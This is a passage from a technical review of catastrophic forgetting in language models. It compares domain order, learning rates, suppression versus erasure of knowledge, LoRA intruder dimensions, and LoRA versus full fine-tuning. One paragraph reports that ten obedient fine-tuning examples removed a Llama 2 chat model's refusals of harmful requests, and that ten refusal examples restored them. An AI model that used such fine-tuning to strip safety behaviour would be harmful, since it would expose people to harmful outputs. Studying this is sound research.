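Over a long sequence, each domain's updates can help some earlier domains and harm others. Yıldız and colleagues trained all the weights of four GPT-2 models on 159 domains, with one pass through each domain and a learning rate of 0.00005. Of these, 27 came from Wikipedia and 132 from academic papers. In the similar order, training started with culture, the subject closest to a public copy of GPT-2's pretraining text, and went through the rest of Wikipedia before moving to the papers. The random order mixed the two collections. The table shows average perplexity over all the domains.

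| Model size | Before training | Similar order, just trained | Similar order, at the end | Random order, just trained | Random order, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 27.90 | 19.46 | 27.52 | 21.04 | 22.47 |
| 345 million | 21.54 | 16.58 | 20.11 | 16.84 | 19.01 |
| 774 million (GPT-2 Large) | 18.89 | 14.33 | 18.68 | 15.13 | 17.19 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.36 | 12.28 | 15.29 | 13.89 | 15.24 |

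Every model finished with a lower average perplexity than it started with, in both domain orders, without adapters or any other protection against forgetting. Scaling-based methods are therefore not the only ones that can bring average perplexity below the pretrained level.

However, the average does not show how much worse GPT-2 Large became on Wikipedia. Its perplexity there rose from 17.77 to 30.18 in similar order (70%) and to 28.96 in random order (63%). On the academic papers, it fell from 19.16 to 15.99 and 14.44, respectively. The papers dominate the average because they account for five-sixths of the domains.

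Forgetting caused most of the Wikipedia increase, but not all of it. In similar order, the average was already 20.42 right after the model trained on each Wikipedia domain, and forgetting later raised it to 30.18. Even separate copies of the model, each fine-tuned on one domain, averaged 17.77, no better than the original model. In some of these domains, the loss rose during training even on an early portion of the training text. Yıldız and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's broad pretraining had given it better general predictions than further training on these pages could.

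The similar order helped learning but hurt retention. GPT-2 Large's slight average advantage over separately trained copies came entirely from the papers, where its perplexity just after training averaged 12.90, against 13.65 for the copies. On average, the models also still performed better than their pretrained versions on domains up to 30 places earlier in the sequence. But perplexity on the earlier domains worsened markedly when training switched from Wikipedia to the papers. When the researchers put the papers first, results got worse on the papers and better on Wikipedia, so a collection's position in the sequence mattered as well as its content.

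The gradient and curvature terms offer a plausible explanation, although Yıldız and colleagues did not measure either. When similar domains follow one another, their gradients probably agree, so training on each helps the next. A long block of papers then keeps moving the weights in directions that suit papers, with nothing to pull them back towards Wikipedia. A random order interrupts these blocks, but it did little for Wikipedia in the end, probably because the papers supplied about five times as much text.

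Similarity between domains also affected performance on domains the model had not yet trained on. In the similar order, before any training on astrophysics, the model predicted it best right after training on physics. In the random order, the smallest model improved steadily on unseen academic domains but was always worse than the original model on unseen Wikipedia domains.

The effect of model size is less clear. Yıldız and colleagues conclude that the smallest model both learned and forgot the most. Its raw perplexity changed most in the similar order, but it also started highest. In relative terms, its average perplexity fell by 30% right after training on each domain, compared with 29% for the largest model. From that point to the end of the sequence, the smallest model's average rose by 41% in the similar order, the most of the four models, but by only 7% in the random order, the least.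 In both orders, GPT-2 Large kept less of its gain than the next smaller and next larger models.

A model can also forget because it has too little spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with six million weights, mostly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on text it had generated itself. With this penalty, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight got worse at English with each improvement in Spanish. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. Limited capacity might also explain why GPT-2 forgot more in the later part of the random sequence. Yıldız and colleagues call this "knowledge saturation" but did not test the explanation.

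### The learning rate

A lower learning rate makes each step smaller, but the model then needs more steps to learn the same amount, so it may not do less damage overall. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* on four models with about a billion weights each: two versions of OLMo, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned all the weights on conversations with an assistant, at a range of learning rates, and measured accuracy on six general multiple-choice benchmarks. At the same training loss, runs with higher learning rates had lost more accuracy.

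Higher learning rates also changed the models' internal processing more. Rofin and colleagues measured the angle between the main directions of variation in the hidden states before and after fine-tuning. At equal training loss, the angle was larger for higher rates, and much of the difference appeared early in training.

To find out why, they examined points along each of the first 100 updates. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but the new task's loss improved less and less with each further increase in distance. Suppose the new task's loss initially falls at 1 nat per unit of length, with curvature 10. A step of 0.05 lowers it by 0.0375 nats, while a step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. Doubling the distance reduces the loss by only a third more, so a run of large steps has to move further in total to reach the same loss.

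Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English to a loss of 3.2 nats, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to the same loss. Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning reduced forgetting, but only up to a point. Below that point, cutting the rate to a tenth meant the models needed ten times as many steps to reach the same result. No step size could remove the remaining damage, which came from the path to the new domain itself.

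Lowering the learning rate during pretraining can make a model forget more when it is later fine-tuned. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the finished model's predictions. Rofin and colleagues estimated how sensitive models are to weight changes by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, both this sensitivity and the forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply when its developers began to lower the rate.

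This is only a correlation, and a direct test did not confirm it. The researchers continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the learning rate, and sensitivity fell slightly in both runs. They suspect that the run was too short, or that using different text from the original disturbed it. Watts and colleagues provide better evidence about the outcome. They varied the length of this final phase in a 60-million-parameter model and found the best balance of learning and forgetting when it took up 5% of training, the shortest length they tried. The pretrained model's own loss was lowest at 20%.

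Rofin and colleagues compared runs by their loss on the training text, so their results do not show how much held-out performance a developer would lose by choosing a lower learning rate. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measured both forgetting and held-out performance. They propose a schedule called FINCH, which keeps the learning rate low while the new text is unfamiliar and raises it as the model learns the text.

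Their reasoning starts from a limit on how much one step can raise the old loss:

Forgetting in one step ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

L is the loss on the current batch of new text, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The square root appears because the size of the gradient is at most a constant times √L. Setting the learning rate η to k/√L, with k fixed, keeps this limit the same at every step. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at 0.00005.

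The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on Galician instructions, chemistry questions, and facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows the results for the invented authors, with forgetting measured as the average change on four general benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B, new-task accuracy | Qwen3-4B, general change | Llama-3-8B, new-task accuracy | Llama-3-8B, general change |
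|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Over all six combinations of model and task, the general changes added up to a loss of 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of about 93%. But on Qwen3-4B, the error in the model's stated confidence still rose by 9.1 points with FINCH, compared with 14.7 with ordinary fine-tuning.

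These differences are large, given that the runs learned the new task almost equally well, but they probably overstate the schedule's benefit. Prashant and colleagues chose the ordinary runs' settings and stopping points only for accuracy on the new task. Settings that gave slightly lower accuracy might have caused much less forgetting. The runs with small learning rates may also have needed more steps, as in Marek and colleagues' experiment.

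The theory covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a common training algorithm that rescales each update, so a smaller gradient doesn't necessarily mean a smaller step. FINCH may work mainly because it starts gently, when Rofin and colleagues saw hidden states change fastest. Its tests covered only one round of fine-tuning, so its effect over a sequence of domains is unknown.

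### Suppressed or erased

A rise in loss on an earlier domain does not show whether the model has lost the underlying ability or merely stopped using it. A suppressed ability may need only a little retraining to recover.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented people so that they knew exactly where the model had learned each fact. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage. At the start of the stage, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, which is a clear case of interference through the gradient term.

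Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, so the retraining could not teach it the answers in the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this after 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The model had kept almost all of the facts but had stopped producing them in answer to the questions, which they call "spurious forgetting".

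Recovery may need very little data. In one experiment, training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that made it fully obedient cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. The model had generated those refusals before it was damaged, so the researchers did not need the original safety data.

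An ability can survive in this suppressed state for a long time, but not indefinitely. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, followed both stages in an artificial language. Each symbol can expand into any of six synonymous pairs of simpler symbols. Four levels of expansion produce a sequence of 16 tokens. They pretrained a small transformer on the whole language, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

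The model soon stopped generating the other three. Its hidden states still represented them as equivalent to the permitted ones, and it could still use them as context to predict what came next. Both properties decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two stages depend differently on the learning rate η. The time until the model stopped generating the expansions was proportional to 1/η, while the time until its representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues explain this through Adam, their training algorithm, which changes each weight by roughly η at every step. If the gradient is consistent, the changes add up and the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the changes are mostly noise from the random choice of training text, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about η√t.

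At a third of the learning rate, suppression therefore takes three times as many steps and decay nine times as many. If learning the new text also takes three times as many steps, the slower run will have gone only a third as far towards decay when it finishes. This would give low learning rates an advantage beyond the one Rofin and colleagues found.

Two further tests support the noise explanation. In one, the researchers changed the loss so that training no longer lowered the probability of expansions that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed just as fast, so continued suppression was not causing the decay. In the other, they pulled the weights gently back towards their pretrained values. A strong enough pull preserved the representations throughout the run, although the model still stopped generating the expansions.

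The researchers found a similar pattern in natural language. A model with 34 million weights, pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone, had almost stopped writing French long before step 100. Its representations of French deteriorated only after about 100 steps, or 3.3 million tokens. When the researchers resumed bilingual training after 100 steps, its French recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took nearly as long as teaching French to a model trained only on English.

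In tests on two larger models that write code, the separation appeared only in some cases. All of these experiments also removed part of what the model had seen in pretraining, which is different from introducing a new domain, so the timings are a poor guide to when, for example, a medical model would no longer recover easily. Zheng and colleagues' high recovery rate may be partly due to their very low learning rate of 0.000005, which would make this kind of decay especially slow.

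Perplexity on an earlier domain does not show which of the two stages a model is in. In the bilingual model, the loss on French text that followed other French text rose early, while the model could still use French context to predict English. The 22.6% rise in medical perplexity at the end of Yao and colleagues' LoRA run could therefore be mostly suppression, which a short period of medical training might reverse, or a deeper loss of medical knowledge.

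A relearning test can help show whether knowledge was erased or only suppressed. Fast recovery may only mean that the material is easy to learn, so Luo and colleagues compared their model with one that had never seen French. Slow recovery doesn't prove erasure. In the artificial language, relearning began to take longer while the representations were still intact, because the model had to undo an increasingly strong suppression.

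## How LoRA updates interfere with earlier domains

LoRA can change a weight matrix in only a few directions, while full fine-tuning can change it in any direction. This restriction does not guarantee that the model keeps what it already knows, because forgetting depends on which directions the weights move in and how far they move, and a low rank limits only the number of directions.

### A frozen matrix and a trained addition

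For an input h, a layer with a LoRA adapter computes

Wh + (α/r) BAh

The matrix A reduces h to r numbers, where r is the rank, B expands them into an output of full length, and the constant α/r scales that output before it is added. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Only A and B change during training. Afterwards the developer can add (α/r)BA to W and discard the adapter, which leaves a model of the original size and speed.

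A rank-r LoRA update to a matrix with n inputs and m outputs trains r(m + n) numbers. In GPT-2 Large, the attention output projection W_O has 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs in each of the 36 layers, so rank 1 trains 2 × 1,280 × 36 = 92,160 numbers and rank 8 trains 737,280. But even a rank-1 update is a column multiplied by a row, which generally has no zero entries, so merging it changes all 1,638,400 weights of each W_O.

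A LoRA update can change the model's behaviour on earlier domains even though W is frozen, because the layer adds (α/r)BAh for every input h, whichever domain it comes from. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the layer adds b multiplied by a·h (ignoring the constant). If a is (0.6, 0.8), a new-domain input of (1, 2) receives 2.2 times b, and an old-domain input of (2, 1) receives 2.0 times b. The layer adds nothing only when the input is at right angles to a, as (4, −3) is. The new domain's loss does not push a towards being at right angles to old-domain inputs.

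Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, work out the first training step. Let G be the gradient of the new domain's loss with respect to W, so that plain gradient descent on all the weights would change W by −ηG. Under LoRA, A stays still in the first step, because its gradient is proportional to B, which is zero. B moves, and the change to the layer is

ΔW = −η (α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

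where A₀ is the random starting value of A. Multiplying by A₀ᵀA₀ keeps only the part of the gradient that acts on r random directions of the input. Random directions have no tendency to spare the old domain. Averaged over random starts, the restriction shrinks the fall in the new loss and the gradient term of the old loss by the same factor, so to first order LoRA begins with the same ratio of learning to interference as full fine-tuning. Any difference has to come from curvature or from later steps, once A has started to move.

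### Carrying adapters through a sequence

The simplest way to train on several domains is to keep updating the same matrices A and B. The total update then has rank at most r, and each new domain partly overwrites the directions that earlier ones used. Yao and colleagues appear to have done this in their main LoRA runs, since the regularised version pulls the adapter back towards its values at the end of the previous domain.

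A developer can instead merge the adapter into W after each domain and start a fresh one. Earlier updates then stay in the weights, but each later update is added to them and also applies to inputs from earlier domains. After eight domains at rank 1, the total change to W can have a rank of up to 8.

Keeping a separate adapter for each domain, and loading only the one that matches the text, avoids this interference completely. However, something has to identify the domain of each text, and no adapter benefits from what another has learned. This approach also does not produce what sequential domain adaptation usually aims for, a single model that works without domain labels.

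Training a separate adapter for each domain does not guarantee that earlier domains are unaffected if all the adapters are active at once. Yao and colleagues trained a new rank-1 adapter for each of eight domains, froze it, and added the next one on top. This gives the same outputs as merging each adapter into the model before starting a new one. The final change on earlier domains was +4.1%, compared with +11.7% for a single rank-8 adapter with the same total of 737,280 parameters. Some of the difference may reflect weaker learning, because Yao and colleagues consider a rank-1 adapter too small to capture its domain fully.

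### Intruder dimensions

One account of the damage looks at what LoRA does to the structure of W. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition of a matrix splits it into a sum of parts. Each part takes the component of the input along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ (the singular value), and outputs the result along a direction u. The v directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. The parts with the largest σ affect the output most.

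Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They took the ten strongest output directions of each fine-tuned matrix and computed the cosine similarity of each one with every output direction of the pretrained matrix. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 that they are at right angles. If a direction's best match fell below a chosen threshold, they counted it as an intruder dimension. (Yao and colleagues build on this finding but credit it to Biderman, whose name belongs to a different comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning.)

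An intruder dimension is a new combination of the old directions, even though it can be nearly orthogonal to each of them. In 1,280 dimensions, for example, an equal combination of 1,280 mutually orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 0.028 with each one.

The researchers examined RoBERTa-base, a small model pretrained to fill in missing words, after fine-tuning on six classification tasks. They also examined Llama 2 7B models that another group had fine-tuned on mathematics or code. LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in Llama 2. Full fine-tuning almost never produced one among the ten strongest directions, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics. In the models trained on code, however, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of unfamiliar directions across the whole matrix.

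LoRA probably creates intruder dimensions because it concentrates its change in a few directions. If an update adds one random direction with a strength greater than the largest singular value of the weight matrix W, that direction becomes the strongest in the new matrix. A full fine-tuning update spreads over hundreds of directions, so it mostly tilts and rescales existing ones. LoRA's update is also the product of two trained matrices, B and A, and multiplying them concentrates the change further by exaggerating whichever directions are already strong. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with all its singular values equal and trained only B, the number of top-ranking intruder dimensions fell sharply. Higher learning rates increased the number.

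In RoBERTa runs at several learning rates, the number of intruders rose with the loss on pretraining text (a rank correlation of 0.97). For Llama 2 the correlation was 0.59. These correlations are weak evidence of causation, since a higher learning rate or longer training could raise both quantities. To test for causation, the researchers multiplied the strength of the top intruder in each matrix of a fine-tuned model by a factor λ, left everything else unchanged, and tested the model again. The table gives results for λ = 0.5. Both columns show relative changes, and "forgetting" is the rise in pretraining loss that fine-tuning had caused.

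| Model and fine-tuning task | LoRA rank | Test accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, textual entailment | 1 | −2.7% | −13.7% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −0.6% | −45.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |

Halving the size of the intruder directions removed between a twelfth and nearly half of the forgetting, usually with a small loss of accuracy. When the researchers shrank a neighbouring pretrained direction in RoBERTa instead, forgetting increased. So intruders cause part of the forgetting. It is less clear whether they are worse than the rest of the LoRA update, which comparing an intruder with a pretrained direction does not test. Under the quadratic approximation, halving the entire update would cut forgetting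 by three-quarters, and that too might reduce accuracy only slightly if training had gone further than the task required.

A later paper, *The Intruder Threshold* (2026), predicts how strong an update must be in each layer before an intruder emerges. The prediction was right to within a factor of two in 82.2% of layers. For updates of equal size, layers above their predicted threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Limiting the update layer by layer cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without hurting performance on the new task. These results make an update's strength relative to the existing matrix a better guide to forgetting than whether an adapter is present. Counting intruders can also mislead, since *VeFA* (2025) found layers with only a moderate number of intruders that nevertheless held a large share of the update's energy.

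Repeated fine-tuning adds to the problem. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks in turn, merging the adapter after each and starting a new one. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. Performance on earlier tasks declined faster with LoRA, at every rank, than with full fine-tuning, and it declined fastest at the lowest ranks, which had the most intruder dimensions. After a single task, LoRA had forgotten less than full fine-tuning.

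The researchers retrained the small output layer that turns the model's hidden states into a label before each test, so the decline is unlikely to be just a mismatch between an old output layer and new hidden states. But they did not shrink the intruders during the sequence to see whether earlier tasks recovered. The only evidence that intruders caused this particular decline is that the intruders and the decline grew together. A similar drift occurs in language modelling. After Yao and colleagues' eight domains, the ten strongest directions of GPT-2 Large's LoRA-adapted matrices had an overlap of only 0.53 with the pretrained ones, where 1 would mean no change.

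### Rank, placement and learning rate

An early study found that adapter size affected forgetting mainly through its effect on learning, although a smaller adapter might be expected to cause less forgetting if LoRA causes it by adding directions. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on general instructions or on recent news articles, with adapters of rank 8 to 256 on every attention and feed-forward matrix. He measured forgetting on Wikipedia text by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the tokens that the original model would have chosen.

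This unusual measure was used because accuracy can hide change. In one test, fine-tuning reduced accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on 67.2% of them.

Forgetting rose with the number of trained parameters and the number of steps, in both cases as a power law plus a constant. It had a simpler, linear relationship with fine-tuning loss, which explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting for the instructions and 97.4% for the news. Runs at all six ranks fell close to the same line. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither early stopping nor a different rank could avoid forgetting at a given level of learning. His runs lasted only 260 steps and used one training recipe, so the line describes only how forgetting increased as training progressed under those conditions. A follow-up paper, *Scaling Laws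 for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), studied full fine-tuning and left adapters to future work.

Other settings can move a model off that line. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared two common choices of the scaling constant α, the fixed value 8 and twice the rank. Both reached equivalent accuracy on the new tasks, but the fixed value led to more forgetting at high ranks and to intruders at every rank. It also left most of the adapter's capacity unused. By one measure, the number of directions a rank-768 update effectively used stayed below 50 with α = 8 and above 100 with α = 2r. Differences between ranks can therefore be partly due to how α was set.

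Yao and colleagues tested LoRA rank and placement on GPT-2 Large over their eight domains, starting with Wikipedia. "All four" in the table means the query, key, value and output projections.

| Rank | Matrices | Learning rate | Numbers trained | In-domain change | Final change on earlier domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W_O | 0.001 | 92,160 | −21.3% | +12.2% |
| 8 | W_O | 0.001 | 737,280 | −24.3% | +11.7% |
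| 16 | W_O | 0.001 | 1.47 million | −24.5% | +13.3% |
| 8 | W_O | 0.0003 | 737,280 | −21.5% | +14.0% |
| 8 | All four | 0.001 | 2.21 million | −23.8% | +21.6% |
| 16 | All four | 0.001 | 4.42 million | −21.4% | +27.4% |
| 8 | All four | 0.0003 | 2.21 million | −24.0% | +15.8% |

On W_O alone, raising the rank sixteenfold made little difference to the final change. Three repeats of the rank-8 run with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the gaps between ranks are not much larger than chance variation. When the sequence began with medical abstracts instead, moving from rank 1 to rank 2 improved the final change from +17.9% to +14.5%, and the model again learned slightly more.

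The learning rate accounts for much of the extra forgetting seen when all four projections are adapted, which Yao and colleagues attribute to wider placement. At a rate of 0.001, rank 8 on all four projections ended 9.9 points worse than rank 8 on W_O. At 0.0003 the gap was 1.8 points, and the wider adapter had learned more. A rate of 0.001 was probably too high for the wider adapter, which learned slightly better and did less damage at 0.0003. Its two runs also contradict Kalajdzievski's rule, because it learned almost equally well in both but forgot different amounts.

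A similar problem may explain a result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. With LoRA on W_O, the in-domain change was −23.7% at rank 1 and −6.4% at rank 8, while the final change was +11.6% at rank 1 and +56.9% at rank 8. Yao and colleagues suggest that useful directions are hard to find with additive updates in such a model, but that does not explain why rank 1 succeeded. Rank 8 learned less and forgot far more, which is a typical sign of unstable training. Repeating the rank 8 run with a lower learning rate would test this.

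The kind of layer LoRA is applied to can also matter. In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two models with fewer than a billion weights that combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. The two kinds of layer alternate in Qwen3.5-0.8B and run in parallel in Falcon-H1-0.5B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 2,000 examples of mathematics, code or conversation and tested it on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, common sense and code.

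Qwen answered 29.7% of school mathematics problems correctly before fine-tuning. After training on conversation, its score was 14.1% with adapters on every layer and 25.8% with adapters on attention only. After training on code, it was 7.8% with adapters on every layer and 18.4% with adapters on attention only. Falcon's mathematics score rose by as much as 10.9 points after training on conversation, so the same adapter placement can lower the score of one architecture and raise that of another.

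Borobia and colleagues recommend adapting only attention, which they describe as the best protection against forgetting in both models. Qwen's results after code training do not fully support this, because adapters on the recurrent and feed-forward layers left it with 22.7%. A four-point gap could easily be chance, though, with one run per setting and at most 256 problems.

The attention-only adapter in Qwen also trained a tenth as many parameters as the full set, but it learned more on mathematics, raising the score by 10.2 points compared with 7.8 for the full set. Code and conversation have no usable measure of learning, so the better retention there may partly reflect a smaller change to the model. Each run involved only one round of fine-tuning, so the results don't show how adapter placement matters when a model is fine-tuned on several domains in sequence.

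### A solvable model of two tasks

Changing the LoRA rank in a language model experiment also changes many other things. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, studied a network simple enough for equations to predict its errors on two tasks throughout training.

Two fixed "teacher" networks, each with five hidden units, supply the correct answers for two tasks. A "student" with ten hidden units learns the first task by ordinary training of all its weights. The researchers then freeze its first layer, J_s, along with the output weights for the first task. To learn the second task, the student trains new output weights and a LoRA update to the first layer:

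J = J_s + (γ/√L) BA

L is the adapter's rank, and γ is a constant. The first task keeps its own output weights, so only changes to the shared first layer can cause forgetting. When the number of inputs is very large, the random effects of individual examples average out, and the errors depend on a small set of overlaps. These measure how closely the student's hidden units and the rows of A align with each teacher's features. Simulations with 1,000 inputs closely matched the resulting equations.

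After moderate training on the first task, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning moves the first layer towards the second teacher, whereas LoRA leaves the old alignment in J_s, and only the adapter's overlap with the first teacher's features can disturb it. LoRA was slower to start learning, so Marchetta and colleagues compared the methods once each had reduced the error on the second task by the same amount.

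As the rank rose from 1 to 10, learning of the second task improved until it levelled off near rank 5, the number of features in the second teacher, but forgetting continued to grow. This differs from Shuttleworth and colleagues' sequence, where forgetting was greatest at the lowest ranks, and from the nearly flat results on GPT-2 Large's W_O. The three studies scale their updates differently and start from very different networks, so none supports a general rule about rank.

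Forgetting was greatest when the tasks were moderately similar, because the second task changed features that the first still needed. Very different tasks used nearly separate features, and very similar ones could share them.

LoRA's advantage disappeared when the student had specialised, meaning that individual hidden units matched individual features of the first teacher. The researchers produced this specialisation by changing the starting output weights and training on the first task for forty times as long. LoRA then reused the specialised units for the second task and forgot as much as full fine-tuning did when both had learned the second task equally well. Marchetta and colleagues consider the unspecialised case more realistic, because developers usually stop training once performance is good enough. But a language model pretrained on trillions of tokens may well have many specialised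 features, and the theory gives no way to tell which case it resembles.

The adapter in these calculations is also initialized differently from standard LoRA. A starts at zero and B starts as a fixed pattern of ones and zeros, so A has to change first. Marchetta and colleagues argue that the usual initialization, with a random A and a zero B, leads to much more forgetting because early learning has to pass through random directions. Their results may therefore understate forgetting in LoRA as most people use it.

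The researchers tested the theory's predictions on ResNet-18, an image classifier, training it normally on one task and then with LoRA on five more. They gave each adapter the same unusual initialization and merged it into the weights at the end of its task. LoRA again forgot less than full fine-tuning when both had learned equally well. The researchers also identified the half of the network's channels that mattered most to the first task. At every rank they tried, about half of the second task's update fell on those channels, as expected if the update were unrelated to which channels the first task needed.

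## Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less when researchers tune each method for the best score on the new domain. A 2024 study established this pattern. Later work also tried lower learning rates and found that full fine-tuning could forget less than LoRA while learning at least as much.

### The 2024 finding

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA by training Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics. They applied LoRA to every attention and feed-forward matrix, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They used both methods for continued pretraining, on up to 20 billion tokens of Python files or mathematical web pages, and for instruction fine-tuning, on questions with answers. The instruction data had about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics,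 and training on it ran for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data).

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured learning with HumanEval (164 Python programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). It measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (school science) and WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to). Guessing would score about 33% on this average, and the LoRA models scored about 64% early in continued pretraining. The table shows the results after 20 billion tokens.

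| Method | Code score | General score after code | Mathematics score | General score after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2% | 63.5% | 15.8% | 63.7% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6% | 62.6% | 16.3% | 62.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4% | 61.7% | 20.2% | 61.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 61.8% |

On code, LoRA learned more and forgot more with each increase in rank, and full fine-tuning learned and forgot the most. On mathematics, full fine-tuning learned far more than LoRA at rank 256 without forgetting more.

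Biderman and colleagues also plotted learning against forgetting for every training length. The next table uses their figures to compare LoRA at rank 256 with a fully fine-tuned model that had learned a similar amount.

| Training data | LoRA: new skill | LoRA: general | Full: new skill | Full: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python files | 22.4% (20 billion tokens) | 61.7% | 21.8% (4 billion tokens) | 59.9% |
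| Code instructions | 49.8% (4 epochs) | 63.1% | 49.7% (8 epochs) | 44.6% |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3% (16 billion tokens) | 62.0% | 22.4% (4 billion tokens) | 62.9% |
| Mathematics instructions | 62.5% (4 epochs) | 59.9% | 64.1% (2 epochs) | 59.9% |

LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on code, and full fine-tuning had the better one on mathematics. The strongest evidence for LoRA comes from training on code instructions, where the two models had almost the same code score but LoRA scored 18.5 points higher in general ability. Weight decay and attention dropout, two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning, barely changed how much the model learned or forgot. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and attention dropout randomly ignores some attention links during training.

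Training length could also change which method looked better. After two epochs on a broad mixture of conversations, mathematics, code and other tasks, full fine-tuning had forgotten less than LoRA and scored at least as well on conversation, mathematics and general knowledge. It then deteriorated, while LoRA needed about four epochs to reach its best results. By the sixth epoch, full fine-tuning had forgotten the most.

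Biderman and colleagues chose learning rates by how well the models learned. In their instruction fine-tuning experiments, LoRA's best learning rate was at least ten times that of full fine-tuning, but in continued pretraining on Python they used 0.00001 for both methods. LoRA's rate may therefore have been too low in the Python experiment, which would have reduced both its learning and its forgetting.

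### Classification tasks in sequence

All of those runs had a single stage of fine-tuning. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) fine-tuned BERT-base on four tasks in sequence. BERT-base is a small model that processes a whole text at once and was built to fill in missing words. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The LoRA adapters had rank 8 and changed only the query and value matrices.

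Over five runs, accuracy on the first three tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 points under LoRA. However, average accuracy over all four tasks was still higher after full fine-tuning (64.5%) than after LoRA (59.5%).

These figures also imply how much each method had learned. Adding the lost points back gives the average accuracy just after training on each task:

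Full fine-tuning: (4 × 64.5 + 3 × 19.9) / 4 ≈ 79.4%

LoRA: (4 × 59.5 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 ≈ 60.0%

Always choosing the more common label would score about 60% on average across the four validation sets. LoRA may therefore have learned almost nothing, leaving it almost nothing to forget. Pandey repeated the experiment on RoBERTa-base, and the same calculation gives 83.0% for full fine-tuning and 60.6% for LoRA.

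A longer task sequence gives similar evidence. When Pandey added two more tasks, LoRA's accuracy on MRPC fell by 35.8 to 37.5 points. About 68% of the sentence pairs in MRPC's validation set are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering "same" to always answering "different" would lose about 37 points. The drop is consistent with a model that learned little about paraphrases and later switched its default answer.

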